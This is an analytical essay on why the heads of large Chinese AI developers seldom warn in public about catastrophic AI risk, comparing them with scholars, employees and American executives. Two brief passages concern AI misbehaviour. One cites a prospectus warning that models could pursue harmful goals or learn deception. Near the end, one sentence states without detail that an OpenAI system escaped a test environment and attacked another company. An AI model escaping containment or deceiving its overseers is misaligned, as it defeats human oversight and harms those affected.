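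The scholars have also taken positions that the government doesn't share. Zeng signed the call for a pause in 2023, according to MIRI, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Neither demand appears in any official text. Zeng also served on the panel that gave DeepSeek a failing grade for safety, which suggests that he isn't acting as a spokesman for Chinese industry.

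Yao and Zhang's clearest conflict with Beijing is over open models. The London statement of April 2026 favoured delaying the release of dangerous open models. Both scholars signed it, and Tsinghua announced their signatures on its website. Three months later, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI, one of the country's most successful exports. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, sees this as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

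It is much harder to find Chinese academics or former executives directly criticising Beijing's push to spread AI through the economy. They ask for rules that would bind every country and leave readers to work out what those rules would mean for China. This gives them more freedom than someone who only relays others' views, but they have to use it carefully.

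## What a serving chief executive stands to lose

A scholar who misjudges what he can say risks his own standing, while a chief executive also risks his company's sales, funding and permissions. Customers, investors, regulators, foreign governments and rivals could all cause trouble for the company because of what he says. There is good evidence that several of these groups have caused trouble for Chinese AI companies, but none of the documented cases started with a chief executive's warning about catastrophe. It is therefore still an inference that such a warning would cause trouble.

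### Customers

Z.ai had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025, some of them in the public sector, and had built models that help cities monitor bus traffic. Officials who buy such systems may not want to explain why they use a technology that its maker calls dangerous.

DeepSeek had both public-sector demand and political favour. By February 2025, at least 13 Chinese city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said they had put its models into their systems, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). Alfred Wu, who studies Chinese policymaking in Singapore, told Reuters that Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang had signalled their approval. "Now everyone just endorses it," he said. Buyers who chose DeepSeek because the leadership approved of it might leave if that approval ended, though this is a guess.

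MiniMax comes closest to describing a link between what a company's representatives say and its sales. Before its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, it told investors that misuse of AI, "whether actual or perceived", could put off potential users even if another company was responsible. It also listed "miscommunication by company representatives" among the incidents that could undo years of work on its brand. A chief executive's remark about extinction could well be such an incident. However, companies disclose even unlikely risks before they sell shares, so MiniMax may not have thought this one likely.

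### Investors

MiniMax lost almost ten dollars for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai lost more than twelve yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of that year, based on figures in Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Companies with losses this large can't continue for long without new money.

Z.ai, which trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, defined the commercial value of artificial general intelligence in its March 2026 results announcement as "Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. A ban on superintelligence would limit the first factor, and Zhang Peng had signed a call for such a ban five months before the announcement.

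Zhang's signature does not seem to have deterred investors. Z.ai opened its share offering about two months later. Retail investors applied for more than a thousand times the shares available to them, and the company raised HK$4.17 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). In July 2026 Z.ai sought about US$4 billion more, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). The minimum price was HK$1,588 a share, compared with HK$116.20 at the listing.

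This is the best evidence on investors, and it suggests that they don't punish warnings. But Zhang was one of tens of thousands of signatories, and many buyers may not have known that he had signed. Others may have assumed that no ban was coming. Investors would probably react differently to a chief executive who said at a results conference that his own product might escape human control.

### Regulators and other gatekeepers

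Before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, built a computing cluster with around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Chinese securities regulators wanted to know why a fund needed so many, a person with direct knowledge of their thinking told Reuters. They decided not to intervene. The cluster was already running when the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022. DeepSeek therefore owes part of its early success to officials who left High-Flyer alone, and Liang has good reason to avoid antagonizing them.

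Private gatekeepers such as app stores can also hurt a company's business. In December 2024 Apple removed an earlier version of MiniMax's chatbot app, Talkie, from its App Store in some countries for about two months. Average daily downloads fell by roughly 16,800. MiniMax told investors that Apple had given no reason and that, to its knowledge, the app was neither defective nor illegal.

Neither episode involved a company head's comments about risk. Chinese executives have been warier of offending regulators since 2020, when the authorities halted Ant Group's listing soon after Jack Ma criticised their policies. But a warning about losing control of AI would agree with what the internet regulator has published.

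### Foreign governments

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The department alleged that Z.ai's research was advancing China's military modernisation, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list*). It also played down the damage, saying it already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang Yushuo, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

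DeepSeek has faced a wider range of restrictions. South Korea and Italy removed its app from their national app stores over privacy. Bureaus of the US Commerce Department banned it from staff devices (Reuters, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices*, 2025), and Virginia, Texas and New York banned it from government devices (Freifeld, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices*, 2025). In April 2026 the State Department instructed American diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese companies that extract and copy the abilities of American models, according to a diplomatic cable described in Satter's *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*.

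These governments cited military links, privacy, data security and theft, and did not rely on a warning from a Chinese chief executive. Liang's silence did not protect DeepSeek. Admitting that Chinese models might escape control could give Washington another argument, but that is speculation.

Governments could also act against an executive personally. Chinese authorities feared that AI executives might be detained abroad and used as bargaining chips in talks with the United States, according to The Korea Times (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place in Europe. A company head who shared that fear might decline an invitation regardless of his opinion of AI.

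### Rivals

MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong the day after Z.ai, so investors could compare the two. It had told investors that real or perceived flaws in its models could drive users away and strengthen its competitors. DeepSeek was also under pressure in February 2025, when it was trying to release its next model before the planned date in early May.

In a market like this, a company head who asked for slower progress would give his competitors an easy sales pitch. No documented case shows a Chinese company using a rival's warning this way. Fear that one might would help explain why Chinese developers have made their safety promises jointly, since a shared pledge makes no single company look hesitant.

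### Beijing's instruction to DeepSeek

The Reuters report on DeepSeek, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried on 26 February 2025, contains the closest thing to direct evidence of a constraint on a Chinese company head. Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval, and that the authorities had asked Liang to keep a low profile because they worried that too much hype would attract unnecessary attention.

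Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees and finance professionals for the article but attributed both claims to one unnamed person "familiar with Chinese official thinking". China's cabinet, commerce ministry and securities regulator did not respond to questions from Reuters, and DeepSeek did not comment.

The Future of Life Institute repeats the instruction in its Index, but links it to an earlier Reuters profile, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, from 28 January 2025, which describes Liang's low profile and his two rare interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves. The claim therefore still depends on one person's account. It is plausible because other reports from the period describe close state supervision of the company. NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports* relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that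 the government had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. High-Flyer was also reportedly holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval.

A chief executive who expects a warning to lose him customers can still decide to give it, but Liang would need permission from officials first, even if his customers didn't care. This restriction seems to have come from DeepSeek's success. Officials worried about hype because the company had become famous, and they might have left a less valuable one alone. Comparing large and small companies is therefore a poor way to separate the effect of state limits from the fear of losing sales, because the most successful companies have the most customers to lose and also get the most attention from the state.

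Nothing in the Reuters account suggests that officials were worried about talk of catastrophe in particular. The instruction covered the media in general, so it would have stopped an unapproved interview about chip prices as well as one about extinction. It also allowed for approval, and the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli gave a gloomy talk about jobs at a state-backed conference later that year.

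Liang said little in public even before DeepSeek became world news in January 2025. He had given no interviews since July 2024, and a former employer described him to Reuters as "low-key and introverted". He can also raise concerns privately. In January 2025 he represented the AI sector at a meeting with Li Qiang, and the public would not necessarily know if he mentioned loss of control there.

Foreign journalists find people at Chinese technology companies hard to reach in any case. A reporter who has written about DeepSeek told the Columbia Journalism Review of "reluctance, fear, and nervousness" about talking to the media, and said foreign outlets have difficulty getting journalists' visas for China.

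### What companies disclose in a prospectus

Companies that list in Hong Kong have to tell investors about serious risks, so a prospectus may disclose what a chief executive would never bring up in an interview. Two of the eight large developers have recently published prospectuses. MiniMax released its prospectus on 21 December 2025, four days after passing its listing hearing, according to Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Z.ai followed on 30 December. Moonshot had not listed when Z.ai did, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu listed in Hong Kong before ChatGPT existed.

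MiniMax says in its prospectus that it is working towards AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. It lists "safety and alignment challenges" among the inherent risks of AI. It warns that models might pursue goals that conflict with the interests of their users or of society, that advanced systems could develop unanticipated abilities "such as strategic planning or deception", and that competition between companies could make the danger worse.

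This comes close to step three on the scale of warnings. But in that passage MiniMax does not say that people might be unable to shut a system down, and the consequences it names are damage to its reputation, scrutiny from regulators and loss of users' trust. The forms of misuse it lists are deepfakes, disinformation, privacy breaches, phishing and chatbots that encourage self-harm. These harms are serious but not catastrophic. Anthropic went further in its own prospectus by warning of existential dangers.

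Some of MiniMax's wording is standard legal language. Another AI company's draft on the Hong Kong exchange's website contains the same phrase about "competitive harm, potential legal liability, and ethical or reputational harm". The passage on deception therefore shouldn't be read as a personal statement by MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie. But his company published it weeks before selling shares, so a Chinese developer can evidently mention misaligned goals to investors without expecting to lose them. A company may even have a commercial incentive to disclose such risks in a prospectus, because investors can complain later about any it left out.

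Z.ai is harder to assess. saranormous, a website that hosts an English text of its prospectus, names three main risks:

- competition and rapid technological change
- dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure
- Chinese regulation of AI

The list of three doesn't include loss of control, though Z.ai may mention it elsewhere. The company's first environmental, social and governance report includes "Science and Technology Ethics" as a topic, alongside information security and customer service (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026). That wording belongs to step one, even though the company's chief executive has signed statements at step four.

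### American and European company heads

The main objection to explaining silence by commercial exposure is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also had customers, investors and regulators, yet all three signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Exposure alone therefore does not produce silence. Senior colleagues signed too, including Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, according to the Future of Life Institute.

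But these three are not typical of Western technology companies. The table draws mainly on the Index and on Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from the end of 2024 that collected statements by the heads of the largest companies.

| Company | Head | Public position on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Signed the extinction statement in 2023 |
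| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Signed the extinction statement in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Signed the extinction statement in 2023 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Named loss of control as a downside in 2023, but said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "Not at all worried" in 2023 about the arrival of AGI |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 |
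| Amazon | Andy Jassy | Praised generative AI in his 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | Has called many such warnings "distraction tactics" |

The heads of Alibaba and Tencent seem similar to Nadella and Jassy. They run large companies with many products, and executives in that position rarely dwell on extinction, whatever their country. The contrast between the three laboratories and the younger Chinese companies that resemble them, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, is more puzzling.

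An American episode shows more clearly than any Chinese one how commercial interests can lead a chief executive to discourage talk of AI catastrophe. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg gave regulation as his reason. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete quotes, he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

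Former executives speak more freely in the United States as well. Bill Gates signed the extinction statement three years after leaving his last formal role at Microsoft. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk" that same month, by which he meant many people harmed or killed. But Kevin Scott signed the statement while he was Microsoft's chief technology officer, so a current executive job did not rule out signing.

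### Do warnings help the leaders of the race?

Altman's signature may have harmed OpenAI less than a signature from DeepSeek's chief executive would harm DeepSeek. A company at the frontier can gain from warnings if they win lawmakers' trust or lead to rules it can meet more easily than newcomers can. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to introduce federal licences and external audits. A company trying to catch up has less to gain, because strict limits might keep it behind. Many Chinese developers also release open models, and talk of catastrophe strengthens the case for restricting them.

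This argument explains some of the pattern, but the leading companies have not behaved as if they wanted strict rules. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought a California bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory. By 2025 Altman was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Obsolete adds that if fear of extinction were good for business, more of the richest technology companies would be spreading it.

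Whether a company is ahead or behind also doesn't predict very well what its head says. Mistral has been chasing the American leaders, which fits the theory, but Musk founded xAI years after OpenAI and still warned that AI might kill everyone. Z.ai is hard to classify. It told investors that one of its models had ranked third in the world across twelve benchmarks in July 2025, so Zhang Peng may have thought he was running a frontier company when he signed that October.

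Personal conviction explains the three laboratories better. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI model to sell and no competitors to hold back. An employee at one of the leading companies told Obsolete that the concern among these companies' founders was usually genuine. If people who already feared AI founded these companies, their candour is weak evidence of how commercial pressure affects an ordinary chief executive.

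Commercial pressure may still have changed how they speak. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in 2025 he predicted that superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable" when it arrived. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 on how well things might go. Obsolete attributes the more optimistic tone to investors, lawyers and, above all, fear of regulation, but allows that both men may have changed their minds. Growth may have made them more cautious for a while, but it didn't keep them quiet. In September 2026, when their companies had far more to lose, Amodei called for slower progress and Altman backed him.

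## People whose positions separate the explanations

People in mixed positions, such as an executive with official backing or a professor with a stake in a company, can help show what holds back company heads in China. The table lists what each explanation, taken alone, would predict for four such people.

| Explanation | CEO at an approved dialogue | CEO signing a foreign letter | Professor with a stake in a company | Employee below the top |
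|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Holds back, because he still speaks for the company | Holds back | Warns like any other professor | Warns more than the CEO |
| Institutional cover | Warns | Holds back | Warns, with a university behind him | Warns only in approved forums |
| Commercial exposure | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back more as the stake grows | Holds back if listeners would blame the company |
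| Differing beliefs | Warns if worried | Warns if worried | Warns if worried | Warns if worried, whatever the CEO thinks |
| Differing invitations | Warns if the organisers invite him | Warns about as often as professors do | Warns, because organisers invite him as a scholar | Rarely warns, because few organisers ask |

If institutional cover explains who speaks freely, a chief executive should warn about AI catastrophe at an approved dialogue but refuse to sign a foreign letter about it. If his role or his commercial exposure is the explanation, he should hold back in both places. Distinguishing between those two requires someone who is commercially exposed but isn't a chief executive, such as a professor with a stake in an AI company or an employee of one.

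### Zhang Peng signed in both settings

Zhang Peng of Z.ai has signed both kinds of text. IDAIS lists him under the Beijing statement of March 2024 as founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, the company's name at the time. The Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, published soon after the letter, names two AI company executives among the signatories, one of them "Peng Zhang". The name is common in China and anyone could sign online, but the institute's AI Safety Index identifies the signatory as the head of Z.ai. Neither he nor the company seems to have commented publicly on the signature.

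The Future of Life Institute counted 15 current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among this letter's signatories, but nobody from the companies' corporate leadership. It found no signatories from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The count may be incomplete, since the newsletter mentions researchers from Meta.

A Chinese chief executive endorsed a ban that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. He is also the only head of a large AI developer, from any country, among the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. Based on either his role or his commercial exposure, one would have expected him to sign neither text.

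His speeches are another matter.

| Date | Occasion | Form | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | IDAIS meeting in Beijing | Signature | 4 |
| By July 2025 | Remarks summarised in the FLI Index | Speech | 3, if the summary is right |
| September 2025 | Launch of a new model | Remarks to the press | None |
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Signature | 4 |
| Probably 2026 | Interview for investors | Interview | None |
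| November 2026 | Forum in Changsha | Speech | 1 |

The earliest of these remarks are the most interesting but the least certain. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhang and his chief scientist, Tang Jie, acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems. If Zhang said both things, he has spoken about catastrophe in his own words. But the institute describes both men's remarks in one sentence, so it isn't clear who said what. The remark about alignment at least fits Zhang's talk in Changsha, where he said he wanted work on superintelligence and on controlling it to advance together.

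On 30 September 2025, about three weeks before the letter came out, Zhang launched the model GLM-4.6 and took questions about superintelligence. His reported answers included no warning about its dangers. He said superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). He also thought the concept too vague for a precise date. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said, as quoted in Business Day's *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence* (2025).

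Zhang's forecast suggests that he had less to lose by signing. If he expected AI in 2030 to be better than people at only some things, that AI would not meet the letter's definition of superintelligence, and the ban would not have applied to anything he planned to sell before then.

The interview for investors probably took place after the letter, because Zhang described users of a foreign social media platform moving to a Chinese one "last year", which seems to refer to the TikTok users who joined Xiaohongshu in January 2025. The interviewer was Fang Sanwen, founder of the investment platform Xueqiu. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* has a translation. Fang asked mostly about technology and business, and came closest to the subject of danger when he asked about people who fear that AI will take their jobs.

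Zhang replied that people had never had to coexist with AI and did not yet know how to do so harmoniously. But he pointed out that humanity had survived earlier upheavals in which people feared being replaced. He concluded that AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution.

Zhang also discussed problems that worry safety researchers in the interview, though he did not present them as dangers. He said that developers judge today's models by their results and cannot explain exactly why they work. He also described five stages toward artificial general intelligence: compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He thought today's models were somewhere in the middle of the self-learning stage. The Beijing statement he signed in 2024 proposed a ban on AI that improves itself without human help. He didn't define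 self-learning precisely enough to show whether Z.ai is moving toward building such AI.

Signing the letter does not seem to have changed his tone, since he was mild at the product launch before it and mild with investors after it. He held the same job throughout, so his role can't explain why he reached step four on some occasions and named no danger on others. His beliefs can't easily explain it either, unless he changed his mind several times in two years.

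Commercial exposure explains the pattern better. Zhang was mildest when he had a product to launch or investors to address. However, he took his strongest positions by signing statements that other people had written, and was milder whenever he spoke for himself. Zhang Ya-Qin, who has no AI model to sell, is also milder in his speeches than in the statements he signs. Signing may be easier than speaking regardless of what a person has to lose.

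Institutional cover explains Zhang's behaviour less well. It fits the Beijing meeting, which had a government-backed host and senior officials in the room. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* had no Chinese host and was run by an American campaign organisation, and Zhang still signed it. He was then more cautious at a forum in China. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the statement, so he may have felt that two eminent scholars protected him as well as an institution would, though this assumes he knew they were signing.

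The signature doesn't appear to have lost him official goodwill. On 2 March 2026, just over four months after the letter, the Beijing Municipal Government's website published *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026), which celebrated Z.ai's stock market listing as a milestone that put Beijing at the forefront of the global race in large models. Officials may have had no objection to the letter, or they may never have noticed one name among tens of thousands.

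Zhang may also have found this letter easier to sign because Z.ai is behind the leaders. Unlike licences or audits, a ban on the most capable systems would stop the leaders first, and Z.ai could keep improving its models until it reached the same limit. Nothing suggests that Zhang reasoned this way, but it is one possible reason he signed a letter that the American leaders did not.

### Is Z.ai a special case?

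Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has joined foreign safety initiatives that its Chinese rivals avoided. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment noted that Z.ai was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign a set of international voluntary commitments, alongside OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It was then third in market share among the Chinese companies that supply language models to businesses. Later that year the Future of Life Institute sent a questionnaire to seven developers, and OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered it, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, so a missing answer is weak evidence about a company's concern for safety.

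The company's origin at Tsinghua is an obvious explanation. Zhang told Fang that the "Tsinghua environment" had given his team more contact with academics abroad, and that they had followed OpenAI's early GPT models when few people in China were discussing them. After its founding in 2019, the company worked mainly on academic applications. People in that environment probably heard the arguments about AI risk early too, and some of the scholars who make them worked at Tsinghua.

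Commercial interest could also explain the signature. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Z.ai's overseas revenue was growing, when the company had been on an American export blacklist for eight months. A reputation for taking safety seriously might reassure foreign customers, in which case commercial exposure would push a chief executive towards signing. But a company that wanted to use the signature this way would have mentioned it somewhere, and in summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found nothing about extreme risks in Z.ai's corporate communications.

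Tang Jie is both a professor of computer science at Tsinghua and Z.ai's chief scientist. He signed the Venice statement in September 2024, although its demand that developers prove their models safe would apply to his own company. His role as a professor predicts that he would sign, while his commercial exposure predicts that he would hold back.

Tang signed, and IDAIS lists his post at Zhipu before his chair at Tsinghua, so any reader would connect his signature with the company. For Zhang Ya-Qin, it lists the university posts first. The order of Tang's posts exposed his employer, whoever chose it, but Zhipu had no public shareholders in 2024, and its investors at the time probably knew its scientists' views.

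Samuel Bowman, who works for Anthropic and is an associate professor at New York University, signed the same statement, also with his company's name first. Neither man ran the company he worked for. In both countries, a second job at a university may make it easier to sign such statements, since the organisers can invite these people, and they can reply, as scientists.

Neither Zhang Peng nor Tang signed the next statement, in Shanghai in July 2025. Z.ai was on the American blacklist by then, and it began selling shares to the public five months later. Zhang signed the call for a ban three months after Shanghai, so his case doesn't support the explanation that the company had become more cautious. That explanation remains possible for Tang, though he may just have been unavailable that week.

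Z.ai is unusual enough that Zhang's example doesn't show that Liang Wenfeng or Yan Junjie could do the same. It is hard to tell whether its university origin, its foreign contacts or its leaders' convictions make it unusual, because Z.ai has all three and no other large Chinese developer has one without the others in a way that would allow a comparison.

### Employees below the top

Zhang Peng was the only Chinese signatory in Beijing who headed a large developer, but the FLI Index was wrong to call him the only industry representative among them. The clearest counterexample is Li Hang, whom IDAIS lists as head of research at ByteDance, a far bigger company than Zhang's company, Z.ai. Tian Tian of RealAI and Tian Suning, an investor who chairs the AsiaInfo group, also signed.

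Li signed only at the Beijing meeting, although IDAIS published signatory lists for three others. The text he signed is at step four, and no IDAIS list includes the head of his company. The role explanation predicts this pattern. As a head of research and a fellow of three international professional societies, Li can sign as a scientist more easily than a chief executive can. Commercial exposure explains the pattern less well, because "Bytedance" appears beside his name and a worried customer would hardly care which ByteDance executive had signed.

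The executives in Beijing also had personal ties to the organisers. Zhang Ya-Qin, who helped found the dialogues, is a director of AsiaInfo Technologies, so he presumably knew Tian Suning. Zhang Peng's company came out of the university where Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin teach. If the organisers mostly invited people they already knew, other executives may have been absent more for lack of connections than out of fear.

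Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, had no such invitation, and officials had reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval. He spoke at a large state-backed technology conference in November 2025, where he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said people would end up entirely free of work, which "will actually shake society to its core", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

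Chen's forecast fits best somewhere between steps one and two on the scale of warnings. He described harm that is much worse than the ordinary harms at step one and could do lasting damage to society. But it would come from AI that works as intended, without anyone misusing it or losing control of it.

Chen's forecast is still comparable with some of the best-known American warnings. The Index's first example for Dario Amodei is his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Chen expected AI to eliminate all jobs eventually. Amodei has also warned about biological weapons and threats to millions of lives, while Chen's quoted remarks include nothing similar.

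Chen's talk is weak evidence that an employee can say what his chief executive can't. DeepSeek appeared in public so rarely that listeners would have taken him to be speaking for the company, so his role that day was closer to a chief executive's than his title suggests. Cover explains the talk better, because he spoke at a state-backed conference and someone in authority had probably approved his appearance. Commercial exposure hardly applies, since by predicting that AI will do all human work, he was also telling customers how capable the product would be.

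Some employees help write official documents but don't give speeches. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to China's internet regulator, lists two writers from Tencent and two from MiniMax. The heads of both companies have signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the document puts much more weight on the risks of the most advanced AI than the conference's earlier publications did. The document also calls for global monitoring of those risks and preparation for emergencies. A contributor to a long document with dozens of writers isn't responsible for every sentence, so this shows only that Tencent and MiniMax allow their staff to work on the subject.

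The same newsletter reported that official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. Experts had written about the danger, but the leaders on the main stage had talked about other things. Companies have the same split between experts and leaders, and it may depend as much on who knows the subject as on who is afraid to raise it.

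Employees in the United States have also sought protection. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and staff from other companies published an open letter calling for a right to raise concerns about AI risk without retaliation. All the current employees signed anonymously, according to the Future of Life Institute, which found no similar case at DeepSeek or Zhipu. Sixteen months later, the 15 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the superintelligence letter, which their leaders did not sign.

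In China, warnings from employees came almost entirely through dialogues between scientists, state-backed events and official reports. The Index lists no one from DeepSeek or Alibaba as a signatory of the superintelligence letter. Among the mixed cases, this evidence best supports institutional cover, and it comes from staff rather than chief executives. But researchers in the United States could easily have overlooked a Chinese engineer among more than 70,000 signatures, and American campaigners may never have sent the letter to anyone at Alibaba.

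### What Chinese students and researchers believe

Company heads may also say little about catastrophe because they don't expect one. The scholars who warn of it seem sincere, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that the experts behind China's AI safety network "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. No one has surveyed Chinese chief executives on whether they share this concern, so the closest evidence comes from the universities where many of their employees studied.

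In April 2024 two researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. The results are in the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024).

| Question | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 12% |
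| Developers worldwide should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |

Most of these students did not share the fears of the most outspoken scholars, although they attended the same universities. Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to think that AI would overtake human intelligence. A university may protect people who warn of extinction, but it doesn't persuade most of its students that the warnings are right.

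About twice as many students supported a pause as feared for the human race. People can therefore want AI development to stop for a while without expecting extinction, and this may be true of Zhang Peng, who signed the call for a ban. Still, when the researchers asked the students which AI risk worried them most, more ranked existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance.

If the heads of the eight large Chinese developers were as worried as these students, one or two of them would see a threat to humanity. One of the eight, Zhang Peng, is known to have signed statements at step four. On these figures, the other seven could be silent because they don't see such a threat, without any pressure from customers, investors or officials.

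The calculation is rough because chief executives know far more about AI than students do, and a worried executive might still keep quiet. The survey is also old, and similar students might be more worried today. Since April 2024, Chinese models have improved a great deal, and an OpenAI system has escaped from a test environment and attacked another company.

An earlier survey by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term AI reached people closer to the industry. It asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers anything from human-level AI to superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 76 percent thought it was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. The centre published these results in May 2023, the same month as the *Statement on AI Risk*. A Chinese executive who also didn't expect strong AI before 2050 would have seen little reason to sign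 a statement about extinction, even if nobody had discouraged him.

Americans seem to be more worried. In a YouGov poll with a very similar question, 17 percent thought AI was very likely to cause human extinction and another 27 percent thought it somewhat likely. Another American survey, which asked about fixed periods such as the next ten or fifty years, got lower figures. National differences in worry may therefore explain some of the difference between American and Chinese company heads, though comparing a poll of adults with a survey of elite students isn't fair.

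Students may also have hidden their real opinions. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat accounts to be paid. The researchers regarded most of the questions as apolitical, but optimism about AI matches government policy, so any self-censorship would probably have made the students look less worried than they were.

### Which predictions failed

The explanations based on role and commercial exposure failed most clearly on Zhang Peng. Both predicted that he would sign neither the Beijing text nor the foreign letter, but he signed both. Tian Tian, who signed two dialogue statements while running a smaller company, is also evidence against them. Commercial exposure also made the wrong prediction about Tang Jie, while role better predicted what he and Li Hang did. Institutional cover correctly predicted that Zhang would sign in Beijing, but not that he would sign the foreign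 letter. It predicted fairly well where employees would speak.

If professors spoke more freely only because they were invited to speak more often, company heads and professors should sign an open letter at similar rates. The best-known mainland signatories of the superintelligence letter are two scholars, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and one company head. China has thousands of professors who work on AI and only eight people who run its large developers, so company heads may have signed at a higher rate than professors. That rate is based on a single signature, however, so the difference could easily be chance.

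These cases do not rule out the explanation that the men hold different beliefs about the risk, but they could hardly have done so. Almost all the evidence of their beliefs comes from what they say and sign, so any silence can be read as a lack of worry. A proper test would be a private survey of executives, or an account from someone who had heard Liang Wenfeng discuss the subject privately.

The failures show that neither a chief executive's job nor his company's interests make a warning impossible in China, though both may still affect the other company heads. Zhang and Tang work for the same company, so their cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two. An executive who drafted a warning and deleted it on his lawyer's advice would leave no trace. One more signature, from Yang Zhilin of Moonshot for example, would double the number of large Chinese developers whose heads have publicly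 reached step four.
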